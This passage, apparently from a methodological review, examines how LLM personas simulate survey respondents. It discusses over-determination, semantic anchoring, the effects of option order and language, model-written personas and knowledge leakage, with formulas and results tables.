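| Paraphrase | You believe that marriage is for life. | Recognise that two sentences mean much the same |
| Neighbouring attitude | You think couples with children should stay together. | Know that people who hold one view usually hold the other |
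| General value | Keeping up the customs of your family and religion is very important to you. | Work out what custom implies for divorce, and weigh it against her other values |
| Unrelated fact | Two people live in your household. | Ignore it |

How close a values persona comes to stating the answer depends on the question as well as the persona's wording. "Following traditions and customs" is a general value that gives only a distant hint about someone's view of divorce, but it nearly states the answer if the question is how religious they are.

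Overlap between the persona and the answer is legitimate evidence when a researcher only wants to predict what Teresa will say. Her view of couples with children is useful for this, and her own answer from last month is even better. Lee and Perelli advise giving priority to people's earlier answers from the target survey when they are available. But the statements in the persona have to come from the person, because a statement invented by a model is not evidence about anyone.

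When a persona nearly states the answer to a question, a model can get it right by copying. Success on such questions therefore can't support the claim that the model works out what follows from a person's values. A useful check is to predict each answer using only the persona line that overlaps with the question, with a weight fitted to other people's answers. If the model does no better than this, there is no sign that it gained anything from the rest of the persona.

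### How tightly the persona fixes the answer

Suchecki and Florès measured how far a persona determines a model's answers, and how far the same facts determine the real person's answers. Their 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 European countries, had answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate change, religion and authority. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered the same questions using personas that listed 31 attributes of each respondent, 21 of them values. None of the 15 questions appeared in the personas.

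For each question, the researchers used ridge regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, once for the people and once for each model. They always tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fitting. They then expressed the predictable part on a common scale, on which the variance of people's answers is 1:

> persona-driven variation = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

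On whether children should learn obedience, for example, the attributes predicted 77.8 per cent of the variance in Gemini's answers, which varied 1.568 times as much as people's. The persona-driven variation was therefore 0.778 × 1.568, or 1.22. The persona alone made Gemini's answers vary more than people's answers vary for all reasons combined. The averages over the 15 questions are less extreme:

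| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation in answers | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Persona-driven variation | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variation | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the actual respondent | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The 31 facts explain about a fifth of the variation among real people, but most of the variation in the models' answers. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. A hundred Portuguese women with Teresa's profile would give quite different answers, because they would have had different marriages, parents and priests, but a model would answer nearly the same way for most of them.

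Over-determination is different from a lack of variety. GPT-5-mini's answers varied much less than people's overall, but they varied more than people's on obedience and loyalty to leaders. The clearest exception to over-determination was interest in politics, where the persona-driven variation was only 0.100 for Gemini and 0.054 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.208 for people. Only a third of the respondents had answered "quite interested", but Gemini gave that answer for 80 per cent of the personas and GPT-5-mini for 89 per cent, so the persona could have little effect.

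Noise in the human answers can't explain the gap. If noise made up 40 per cent of the variance in people's answers, about the share Ahn and colleagues found in Twin-2K-500, the attributes would explain 32 per cent of the stable part, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in human answers to a typical question to close the gap.

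Repeating the question does not restore the missing variety either. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini every question three times for each of 1,000 personas. Its answers to the same prompt varied by 0.098 on the common scale, about an eighth of the 0.808 variation among people that the attributes do not explain.

The "typical answer" in the table is what the regression, fitted to other people's answers, predicts for someone with the same 31 attributes. Both models' answers are closer to it than the respondents' own answers are, and Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models give something like the expected answer for a profile. But real people's answers scatter widely around any prediction, so a model can easily be closer to it than they are. After correction for each model's average error on each question, the mean squared distance from the typical answer was 0.587 for Gemini, 0.434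 for GPT-5-mini and 0.808 for people. The typical answers themselves have a variance of only about 0.2, so giving everyone the average answer to each question would come closer than either model. The models get the general direction of the differences between profiles right, but on many questions they exaggerate them.

### Which lines of the persona matter

To find out which attributes drove the answers, Suchecki and Florès divided the predictable part of the answers among the 31 attributes using Shapley values, as Abels and colleagues did for their survey items. This is difficult because the attributes overlap. For example, caring about nature is more common in some countries than in others, so each of these two attributes partly predicts the other.

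How much an attribute improves the prediction depends on which others are already in the regression, so the method averages the improvement over many orders of adding them. Suppose that caring for nature alone explains 10 per cent of the variance in some answers, country alone explains 6 per cent, and the two together explain 14 per cent. If nature is added first, it gets 10 points and country gets the remaining 4. If country is added first, it gets 6 and nature gets 8. The averages are 9 for nature and 5 for country, which add up to 14.

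One of the 15 questions asks how far people feel a personal responsibility to reduce climate change. "Caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 24.9 per cent of the predictable part of people's answers, second to country at 32.3 per cent. Its share was 53.5 per cent in Gemini and 62.4 per cent in GPT-5-mini. The predictable part was also larger in both models, so the actual amounts differ even more. On the common scale, caring for nature contributed 0.054 to people's answers, 0.251 to Gemini's and 0.402 to GPT-5-mini's.

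The models give great weight to the attribute closest in meaning to the question, a pattern Suchecki and Florès call semantic anchoring. The next table shows five questions with an obvious counterpart among the 21 values. Each cell gives that value's share of the predictable part, followed by its contribution on the common scale.

| Question | Closest value | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
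|---|---|---|---|---|
| How religious are you? | Following traditions | 40.6% (0.108) | 20.1% (0.141) | 31.1% (0.185) |
| How worried are you about climate change? | Caring for nature | 47.5% (0.079) | 47.6% (0.138) | 69.8% (0.253) |
| Do you feel responsible for reducing climate change? | Caring for nature | 24.9% (0.054) | 53.5% (0.251) | 62.4% (0.402) |
| Should children learn obedience? | Following rules | 10.4% (0.024) | 39.1% (0.477) | 67.3% (0.818) |
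| Should government reduce income differences? | Equal treatment | 14.1% (0.013) | 47.6% (0.175) | 67.0% (0.230) |

On all five questions, the persona value closest to the question contributed more to both models' answers than to people's, but the size of the gap varied widely. How much people value following traditions is a good guide to how religious they are, and its contribution was less than twice as large in the models as in people. Wanting equal treatment is a poor guide to whether someone wants the government to reduce income differences, yet its contribution was more than ten times as large in both models as in people. A person can want equal opportunities and still oppose redistribution, and the models' answers largely failed to reflect this.

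The models differed less from people in the attributes' shares than in the amounts. For worry about climate change, caring for nature had the same share in Gemini as in people, and for religiosity, tradition had a smaller share in both models than in people. The models also depended on a single attribute about as much as people did. Averaged over the 15 questions, the leading attribute accounted for 36.2 per cent of the predictable part in people, 33.6 per cent in Gemini and 36.4 per cent in GPT-5-mini. But the leading attributes were different. Values as a group accounted for 37 per cent in people, 53 per cent in Gemini and 70 per cent in GPT-5-mini, while country accounted for 32, 14 and 9 per cent respectively.

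When no value was close to the question, the models used other facts. For confidence in one's ability to take part in politics, their leading attribute was years of education, which came second among people, after country. For life satisfaction, the leading attribute was how well the household copes on its income, in both models and in people.

The evidence for anchoring would be stronger with a measure of how closely each attribute resembles the question. Suchecki and Florès report none, so the pattern depends on judging the resemblance from the labels. They have released their answers and analysis code, so another researcher could measure the similarity in wording for each of the 465 combinations of attribute and question. They could then test whether that similarity predicts the weight a model gives an attribute, after controlling for how well the attribute predicts people's answers.

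### Withholding the strongest cues

A regression can show that an attribute and an answer are associated, but not that the model used the attribute. Suchecki and Florès therefore removed the three leading attributes for each question from 1,000 personas and asked GPT-5-mini again. They deleted the three lines in one version and replaced each value with "not recorded" in another, to rule out prompt length as the cause of any change.

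Persona-driven variation fell from 0.427 to 0.230 when the lines giving the three attributes were deleted, and to 0.219 when their values were replaced with "not recorded", so about half of it depended on those attributes. More than half of the answers changed, compared with about 30 per cent when the same prompt ran twice. GPT-5-mini's answers also became more uniform, with the most common option rising from 45 to 55 per cent of answers, and they did not become more hesitant.

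It partly replaced the missing attributes with others. The 28 attributes left in the persona had explained 0.184 of the variation when the model could see all 31. They explained 0.230 once the others were gone, which recovers about a fifth of what the withheld attributes had added. In an earlier run that removed attributes one at a time, the second-ranked attribute took the lead in 13 of the 15 questions after the first was gone. The substitutes differed from question to question:

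| Question | Attributes withheld | New leading attribute | Persona-driven variation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | Caring for nature, understanding different people, equal treatment | Helping others | 46% or 29% |
| Loyalty to leaders | Following rules, strong government, tradition | Freedom, or equal treatment | 10% or 9% |
| Allowing immigrants of another ethnic group | Equal treatment, understanding different people, country | Trying new and different things | 126% or 118% |
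| Interest in politics | Equal treatment, strong government, freedom | Years of education | 157% or 153% |

Where a cell gives two entries, the first is for deleted lines and the second for "not recorded".

The replacements suggest that the model does more than match words. The phrase "trying new and different things" doesn't mention foreigners, so the model must have connected a taste for novelty with openness to newcomers. That connection is plausible, but after country, the best predictors of the respondents' own views on immigration were education and household income, not a taste for novelty. For interest in politics, by contrast, withholding three values made education the strongest influence on the model's answers, and education is also one of the best predictors in people. The amounts there are very small, though, rising from 0.028 to 0.045.

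Suchecki and Florès did not report how well the new answers agreed with the respondents, so it is unknown whether these substitutions helped. If GPT-5-mini had been giving the line about caring for nature about the right weight, its agreement with people should have fallen when the line was removed, by about as much as a regression's accuracy falls when it loses the same line. If it had been giving the line far too much weight, agreement might have fallen very little, or even improved.

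Several features of the design may have enlarged the effect of the values. Suchecki and Florès always put the 21 values last in the persona, directly before the question, although the order of a prompt's parts can change a model's answers. The prompts, all in English, told the model to role-play "a consumer", an odd way to introduce questions about religion and loyalty to leaders. Both models are small and date from 2025, and the masking and repetition experiments used only GPT-5-mini. Over-determination appeared in both models and on most questions, but its size could be quite different with another prompt or a larger model. Florès also founded a company that offers synthetic samples, but the company had no role in the study.

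### Personas written for the test

The attributes in that study at least came from real respondents. In other studies a model writes the persona, possibly with information about the test's topic. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of persona on 30 tests drawn from published research on people's attitudes and behaviour towards online security and privacy. They used twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

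The simplest persona listed only sex, age, education and income. For the other three personas, a model turned these facts into a description of 120 to 150 words. One was a general life story. Another added the person's attitudes to security and privacy. The last, which Li and colleagues call scenario-primed, added tendencies relevant to the particular test. For a test about app permissions, it might include the detail that Marcus "accepts app permissions quickly when the app seems useful".

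In one test, users see a website's sign-up page with or without a visible link to a privacy policy. In the original research, people gave real information more often when the link was there. Simulated users whose personas described general attitudes to security entered fake or partial details in 99 or 100 cases out of 100, whether or not the link was present. With scenario-primed personas, all 100 did so without the link, but only 21 did so with it. These users often mentioned the link as a reason to trust the site.

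The scenario-primed persona reproduced a published effect that the other persona missed. This is less impressive because a model invented the persona's tendencies with the scenario in mind, rather than describing real people without reference to the test. If a persona describes someone who trusts sites with clear privacy policies, the model only has to connect that tendency to the scenario.

The scoring also makes the result look better than it is. For the behavioural tests, Li and colleagues divide the rate of the behaviour in one condition by its rate in the other. When this ratio, r, is between 1 and 100, meaning that the effect runs in the published direction, the score is

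> score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

The formula does not include the size of the human effect, so it rewards over-determination. If people were 1.2 times as likely to give real details when they saw the link, a simulation that matched them exactly would score 52, and one that exaggerated the ratio to 10 would score 75. A jump from no real details at all to 79 per cent is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has the size of the effect right.

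On other tests, scenario priming made the simulations worse. One survey item asks whether people shred or burn personal documents. With general security personas, 461 of 759 simulated respondents chose the top of the five-point scale and the rest chose one of the next three points, many explaining that they didn't own a shredder. With scenario-primed personas, 754 chose the top, because the persona came so close to stating the answer that it removed nearly all differences between respondents. Across all attitude tests, scenario-primed personas scored 54.5 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for general security personas. On behaviour, scenario-primed personas scored highest, but they beat plain demographics by less than two points.

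A persona written for a test can push a model toward the wrong answer as strongly as toward the right one. In at least one case, scenario priming reversed an effect. People disclose more on a casual-looking website than on a professional-looking one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced this with demographic personas, scoring 76. With scenario-primed personas it scored 1, because the simulated users treated the casual quiz as a threat and trusted the professional survey.

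A fairer reading of the successes is that a persona written with the scenario in mind may draw the model's attention to a feature that real people notice. On this reading, the general security personas failed because they produced the same distrust everywhere. One could test this by having the persona written by someone who has seen the sign-up page but doesn't know that the privacy link is the feature under study. If the effect remained about as large as it is in humans, the persona would have helped without the model being told what to react to.

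### Overlap in the earlier gains

Abels and colleagues built their value personas from ten survey items, which cover attitudes close to those being tested as well as general values. The item on homosexuality, for example, shares its wording and scale with the test question about divorce. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain over other prompts, because the value personas did better on most of the questions.

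Abels and colleagues could estimate how much of the gain comes from inference by ranking the 35 test questions by their similarity to the ten items and checking whether the advantage over demographic personas persists on the least similar questions. Their focus on national averages also hides over-determination. If a model makes traditional Ghanaians too strict about divorce and untraditional ones too lenient, the errors partly cancel in the average.

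The problem is greater for the value profiles that Sorensen and colleagues inferred from people's ratings, because the ratings used to write a profile and the ratings used to test it came from the same task. If every item is a possibly hateful comment, a profile that mentions a high tolerance for offensive language comes close to stating the answer to all the remaining items. The OpinionQA questions in the experiment all came from a single Pew poll, so many test questions probably closely resembled questions used to write the profile.

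Two ready-made profiles were enough to keep 51 per cent of the usable information in people's earlier OpinionQA answers, so a model could get about half of the benefit by sorting people into two types. This makes the results weak evidence that a model can apply someone's values to a new subject. Showing that would require taking the profile from one task and testing it on another, such as using a profile based on hate-speech ratings to predict answers to moral dilemmas. The profiles can still serve the purpose Sorensen and colleagues had in mind, which was to describe how raters differ and predict their next ratings.

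Longer personas also make overlap harder to avoid, because each added answer may be close to the question being asked. Such overlap occurred in the interviews collected by Park and colleagues. Yet length doesn't guarantee a benefit. Suchecki and Florès cite a reanalysis of the Twin-2K-500 digital twins in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers, but the sample was too small to rule out an improvement in the correlation with people.

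### Is it a mistake to use the closest cue?

How much a person cares about nature is an obvious clue to how much they worry about climate change, and it is the best single predictor in the human data. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, naming only the relevant values also worked better than giving a full profile, although the score measured agreement with the profile, not with the user's decisions.

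On this view, the models choose sensible cues but give them too much weight. Suchecki and Florès borrow terms from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who distinguished how well a cue predicts something from how heavily a judge relies on it. They also cite Robyn Dawes, who found in 1979 that a simple rule applied consistently to a few cues often predicts better than expert judgement, even when the weights are wrong.

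The published figures allow a rough test of how much of the error is a matter of weight. Take the variance of people's answers as 1 and correct each model's average on each question. The expected squared error for an individual is then

> error = 1 + s² − 2 × r × s

where s is the spread of the model's answers relative to people's and r is their correlation with the actual respondents. Giving everyone the item mean has an error of 1. With the average figures for the 15 questions, Gemini's error is about 1.35 and GPT-5-mini's about 1.21. If a researcher multiplied every predicted deviation from the average by about 0.3, the errors would fall to 0.92 and 0.93, slightly better than the item mean.

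Most of the error therefore arises because the models' answers for different personas are about three times too far apart, a flaw already conceded in the defence. But shrinking those differences doesn't change the correlation with the respondents' answers, which stays at 0.28 and 0.26. The regression reached 0.44 with the same 31 attributes, and its error was 0.81. It was fitted to other people's answers, which the models weren't given, but part of the remaining gap must still come from the relative weights of the attributes. Caring for nature should have a large weight in predicting worry about climate change, while equal treatment should have a small one in predicting views on redistribution, and shrinking all the differences by the same factor can't correct both weights.

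This distinction also suggests a way to separate inference from overlap. Researchers could choose persona lines and questions so that closeness of meaning and usefulness for predicting people vary independently:

| | Line predicts people's answers well | Line predicts people's answers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Close in meaning | Caring for nature, and worry about climate change | Equal treatment, and reducing income differences |
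| Distant in meaning | A value that the question's wording doesn't suggest, chosen from human data | Household size, and obedience in children |

A model that infers what people's values imply and a model that matches meanings should both use the line in the top left cell and ignore it in the bottom right, so those cells reveal little about which kind of model it is. The other two cells tell them apart. A model that infers should make good use of a distant line that predicts people's answers and give little weight to a close one that doesn't, while a model that matches meanings should do the reverse.

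The existing data cover only one of the two decisive cases. For equal treatment and redistribution, both models behaved as overlap predicts. To test the other case, researchers would have to search a large survey for values that predict answers people wouldn't think to connect with them, then show a model those values after removing every line that comes closer to stating the answer. They should measure how often the model agrees with the actual respondents and compare that with a regression using only the same lines.

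## Wording, format, authorship and what the model already knows

A persona can bring a model's answers closer to people's even if nothing in it comes close to stating an answer and the model doesn't use the described person's values. The cause may be the wording of the description, the order of the options, the language of the question, who wrote the persona, or what the model has memorized about the question. These influences are a problem mainly when they affect the persona prompt more than the no-persona prompt, because the difference then looks like an effect of the persona.

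### One description in several formats

A persona prompt can state "You are a Hispanic woman" or present the same two facts in an imitation interview. If one version produces better agreement with human answers, the reason can't be that it contains more information about the person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* measured such differences in five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered 100 OpinionQA questions as members of eight groups defined by race and gender, with each of the nine common wordings. The researchers then calculated the Wasserstein distance between the models' probabilities and the real groups' answers.

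The interview format reduced the distance in four of the five models, by between 0.006 and 0.019. Random answers had a distance of 0.25, so the improvement is small. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the distance fell only when the interview stated the person's race and gender. It stayed at 0.14 when the interview gave a title and surname instead.

The paper also recommends names, mainly because of results from a different task. When the models wrote self-descriptions as members of 15 groups, names such as "Ms. Garcia" made the descriptions less stereotyped in every model. On the survey questions, however, names reduced the distance in one model, increased it in another and made no significant difference in the other three. Some of the drop in stereotypes may have occurred because the models didn't connect the name with the intended group. For example, given surnames common among Black Americans,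 they sometimes described a resident of France.

Wording can have unintended effects. When OLMo-2-32B was prompted, entirely in English, to think of a Hispanic person, a language classifier labelled 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions as not English. In the interview format, the figure was zero.

The interview format may do better on survey questions because it makes models less certain. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option more than 99.9 per cent of the probability in 88 per cent of cases. Its distances from the human answers were mostly no better than those of random answers, even though it was good at identifying a group's most common answer. Any wording that lowers such a model's confidence will bring its probabilities closer to people's, whichever group the persona names. Researchers could test this explanation by adjusting the model's confidence under each format to fit some of the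 human answers, then comparing the formats on other questions. The experiment also did not include a prompt without a persona, so it ranks persona formats but does not show that any of them beats the bare question.

### What survives rewording

Borah and colleagues found more stability when they rewrote their prompts about custom and personal preference in five formats, including a questionnaire, ordinary prose and a version cut to the essentials. In all five, models matched people better on what is socially appropriate than on what they would do themselves, and personas did not consistently improve the match.

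The format still affected the results considerably. The shortest prompt raised agreement with people by 11.7 percentage points and lowered the average error by 8.6 points, largely because it made models follow custom more often. The largest improvement from a persona in any open-weight model was a 6.1-point fall in error. If a researcher had used the shortest format for the persona prompt and a longer one for the comparison, the format alone could have produced a larger apparent persona effect than the personas did.

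Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, looked at the effects of single attributes. They changed one line of a persona and measured how far the model's preference between two answers, A and B, moved:

> persona effect = ln(odds of A with one value of the attribute) − ln(odds of A with another value)

If the odds of A are 3 to 1 when the persona values tradition highly and 1 to 1 when it does not, the effect is ln 3 − ln 1, or about 1.10. The study measured the effects of 57 attributes in seven families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For each attribute and type of question, it estimated a multiplier for how much that training strengthened or weakened the effect.

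In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, these separate multipliers predicted persona effects on 45 newly written questions significantly better than a single multiplier for everything, though the improvement was modest. The effects in those models therefore have some regular structure.

The pattern of multipliers often failed to carry over to another prompt. For example, training might double the effect of religion and halve the effect of age under one wording of the persona. If this pattern reflects how the model treats religion and age in general, it should also help predict their effects under another wording. But in all six families tested, multipliers learned from the new wording predicted better than those reused from the old one. In OLMo-3, Tülu-3 and Llama-3.1, the reused pattern was misleading, because it did worse than a single multiplier. Multipliers taken from another model were no better, and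 did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 combinations. A more flexible way of reusing multipliers removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a simple correlation makes the multipliers look more stable under rewording than they are. The multipliers before and after rewording correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the average multiplier. The high correlations mostly reflected what all the attributes had in common, much as item means inflate agreement between predictions and people.

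Some changes mattered less. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern remained useful in four of six families, and in a separate study it carried over between five country contexts. The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear, because broad conclusions, such as which questions are harder or whether personas help overall, can hold under a new format while the effects of individual attributes change. A claim that Teresa's attachment to custom moves a model's answer by a certain amount needs support from results with several wordings.

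A trait's effect also needs to be tested inside a complete persona. When Zhou and colleagues placed a single trait in a full profile, its effect in the models without assistant training shrank to between 2 and 10 per cent of its size in a one-line persona. They could not tell whether the cause was the other traits, the length of the prompt or the position of the line. Whatever the cause, results from one-line personas may be a poor guide to the long personas that researchers use to simulate individuals.

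In six of eight comparisons on OpinionQA, the version of a model that reacted more to personas matched human answers less closely. Overconfidence explained most of this, since adjusting each model's temperature to fit human answers removed nearly all of the difference. After that adjustment, persona prompts still did better than matched prompts without the attribute, which is good evidence that some of the gain from personas does not depend on confidence. But on a separate set of questions, the models got the direction of differences between groups right only 57 to 70 per cent of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95 per cent of the time.

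### The order of the options

Some models favour an option because of its place in the list. Borah and colleagues checked this by showing the same choices in both orders. The table gives the share of cases in which each model said that it would follow the local custom:

| Model | Custom listed as A | Custom listed as B |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 78% |
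| DeepSeek-7B | 62% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93% | 68% |

Moving the custom from first to second place more than doubled the share for OLMo-2-7B. Llama's answers hardly changed here, but when the question was what would be socially appropriate, its share fell from 93 to 80 per cent.

A model's tendency to pick the option in one position can make a persona prompt look more effective than it is. Suppose most people choose the first option, and a long description before the question makes a model more likely to pick whatever comes first. Agreement will then rise whatever persona is described. Borah and colleagues randomised the order of the options in their main benchmark, so this tendency doesn't favour custom or personal choice on average. But randomising the order doesn't make a model use the information in the persona or the dilemma. A model that always picks B would still follow custom half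 the time for every persona and every dilemma.

A stricter control is to ask each question with its answer options in both orders, with and without the persona, and average over the two orders. Researchers can likewise reverse a scale that runs from "never" to "always". *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* kept the order fixed, so part of the difference between its formats may come from the position of the options. Zhou and colleagues reversed the order, and their main evidence from OLMo-3 held up.

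### A favourite colour as a control

Adding a persona can change a model's accuracy even when the persona is irrelevant to the task. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told nine open-weight models from 2024 that they had one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, then gave them 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the kind of detail, these personas significantly changed accuracy in 14 to 59 per cent of the tasks, with drops of almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

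The measure makes the models look fragile because it takes the worst result from each set of names or colours. By chance alone, the worst of 12 results will usually be below average. But a regression over all the results still showed a significant average loss, so picking the worst result doesn't fully explain the loss.

In 3 to 14 per cent of tasks, even the least helpful name or colour raised accuracy above that of the prompt without a persona. These cases are the more worrying ones for a study of persona gains, because a researcher who had tried only a relevant persona might have credited its content with an improvement that any short description would have brought.

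Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested models on questions with correct answers. Nobody knows how often the same thing happens with value judgements, but their control would be easy to use there too. Colours would make a better control than names, because a name also suggests gender and ethnicity, which may be relevant to a moral or political question.

Together with a stranger's persona, as in the shuffle test, this control divides any gain into parts:

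> total gain = (irrelevant persona − no persona) + (stranger's persona − irrelevant persona) + (own persona − stranger's persona)

Suppose a model's answers differ from a respondent's by an average of 24 points without a persona, 21 with a persona that gives only a favourite colour, 19 with a random stranger's values and 17 with the respondent's own values. Of the 7-point improvement, 3 points come from having any description, 2 from describing somebody's values and 2 from describing the right person's values. Only the last 2 points support a claim that personas help the model match individuals. If the strangers come from the same country as the respondents, a study of national averages can also count the 2 points from describing somebody's values, because a random Portuguese respondent's values carry information about Portugal.

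### Who wrote the description

Census tables give age, sex, race and place of residence, but not what people believe or enjoy, so researchers often ask a language model to invent the rest of a persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects simulated opinion. They used six open-weight models to generate about a million American personas with four levels of invented detail. The simplest personas used only census data. The second level added facts such as income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed categories. The third included subjective details such as party and leisure interests, and the fourth used free-form life descriptions.

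The more of the persona text a model wrote, the further the simulated votes moved from the real ones, always towards the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, census personas came closest to the 2024 presidential result, while with free-form personas every state voted Democratic. The pattern remained when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes.

The error can therefore arise when a model writes the personas. If that model creates too many environmentally minded arts lovers, a second model that plays each of them perfectly will still produce the wrong election result. On a further 20 questions about tastes and opinions, personas with more invented content leaned towards environmentally friendly cars, humanities degrees and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show a drift but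 not measure the error.

Personas with more invented content were also more detailed, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of invention and detail. Detail alone is unlikely to have made predictions worse, since predictions improved when Park and colleagues took the details from interviews with the people being simulated.

Invented details lowered agreement in this experiment, but they could just as easily raise it. In a population to the left of a model's usual answers, the same leftward drift would bring the simulation closer to the truth and make the persona look successful. Researchers can check for this by prompting the model with the same census facts, with and without the invented text. They can also compare the invented attributes with known figures. If 70 per cent of the personas for a state are Democrats but only 45 per cent of its voters are, the simulation starts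 from the wrong population, even if its result looks good.

### The language of the question

Studies that compare countries often translate the whole prompt, which changes the persona and the question at once. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, varied the two separately for JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV gives a probability for every answer option instead of writing text. It answered a 24-item questionnaire based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and how far people accept unequal power. The study used 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched by age and gender, in English and Arabic.

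They compared the difference between JEV's Saudi and American personas with the difference between the two countries' published scores:

> share covered = Σ (model's difference × published difference) / Σ (published difference)²

The sums run over the six dimensions. A result of 100 per cent means the model's answers moved as far in the published direction as the published scores. JEV's result was 87 per cent in English and 62 per cent in Arabic. For example, in English JEV's Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones that nobody should break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic the two gave the same answer. When Asseri and Asseri combined instructions in one language with questions in the other, they found that the smaller difference in Arabic was linked mainly to the language of the questions, not the language of the persona description.

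The higher share in English does not mean better agreement overall, because the measure ignores movement in other directions. The total mismatch satisfies

> mismatch² = (1 − share covered)² + (movement in other directions)²

with everything measured relative to the size of the published difference. In English, the two parts were 0.13 and 0.61, which gives a mismatch of 0.62. In Arabic the mismatch was 0.60. The personas differed more in English, but not more accurately. Much of the error came from long-term orientation, where JEV placed Saudis well below Americans although Hofstede's scores place them slightly above. The published scores are themselves a rough standard, since they come from different samples and periods.

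It is unclear why the language of the questions mattered. JEV's developer says the model was trained mainly on English text, so it may process Arabic questions less well and vary its answers less from person to person. Translation may also slightly change what the questions mean to human respondents, which could be tested only by having Saudis answer in both languages. Format is a less likely cause, because the national difference kept the same direction in all eight versions of the prompt, including one that reversed the answer scale.

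Comparing a persona prompt in Arabic with a no-persona prompt in English can distort the persona's measured gain, because the language changes too. A sound design uses all four combinations of persona language and question language, plus a no-persona prompt in each question language. Translation alone can't replace a persona. When no persona was given, JEV's answers were closer to its American personas than to its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and request format. Wedgwood and colleagues also saw little benefit from translation alone.

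### Familiar scenarios with a few words changed

A model may also agree with people because it has met the question before. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this with 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, on which models were already known to match human ratings closely. The researchers changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a great deal. They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models:

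| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, altered scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

CENTAUR is a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on the results of psychology experiments, but that training made almost no difference here. In one scenario, someone campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When the researchers changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully", people's average rating fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81.

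These results show that the models often missed what the new words meant, but not that they had memorised human ratings. GPT-4o-mini may instead have recognised a familiar kind of sentence and overlooked the change, or taken it for a mistake, although the instructions said that odd wording was intentional.

The near-perfect correlations on the original scenarios were also easy to achieve, because people typically rated those acts between 2 and 3.5 points above or below zero and rarely in between. A model that only sorted the acts into good and bad would correlate with people at about 0.99. The altered scenarios drew more moderate ratings, which are harder to match, so some of the drop in correlation would have occurred even if the models had never seen the originals. All four models are also old, and newer ones may interpret the altered sentences better.

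The experiment's design would suit personas, although it used none. A researcher could take the case of the widower who wants to keep living alone and change a few words so that he wants to move in with his daughter. Rui, who puts personal freedom first, should switch from leaving the widower where he is to supporting the move. Teresa, who thinks old people belong with their children, should support the move in both versions. A model that relies on the story's familiar outline will fail to change Rui's answer, and one that reacts only to the new words may change Teresa's as well.

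### Knowledge the person would not have

The model also brings its own knowledge to every persona. A bakery worker who left school at fifteen may never have heard of an obscure charity or food additive, while the model playing her may have read a great deal about both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, call the result knowledge leakage. Ratings have no right answer that would expose it, so they paired each of 178 obscure real items with an invented one that looked similar, such as psyllium husk, a food supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented item that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. The measure of leakage is

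> leakage = rating of the real item − rating of its invented twin

on a scale from 1 to 7. Five versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 gave the ratings, using personas who knew little about the subject. In the main test, the prompt also stated that the person had never heard of the item.

When the known facts about an item were favourable, the models rated it 0.32 points higher than its twin. The difference appeared in all five models and ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. Asking the personas what they knew would not have revealed this difference. In a separate check on two of the models, with 96 questions per model, personas who had been told they didn't know a real item never claimed to know it.

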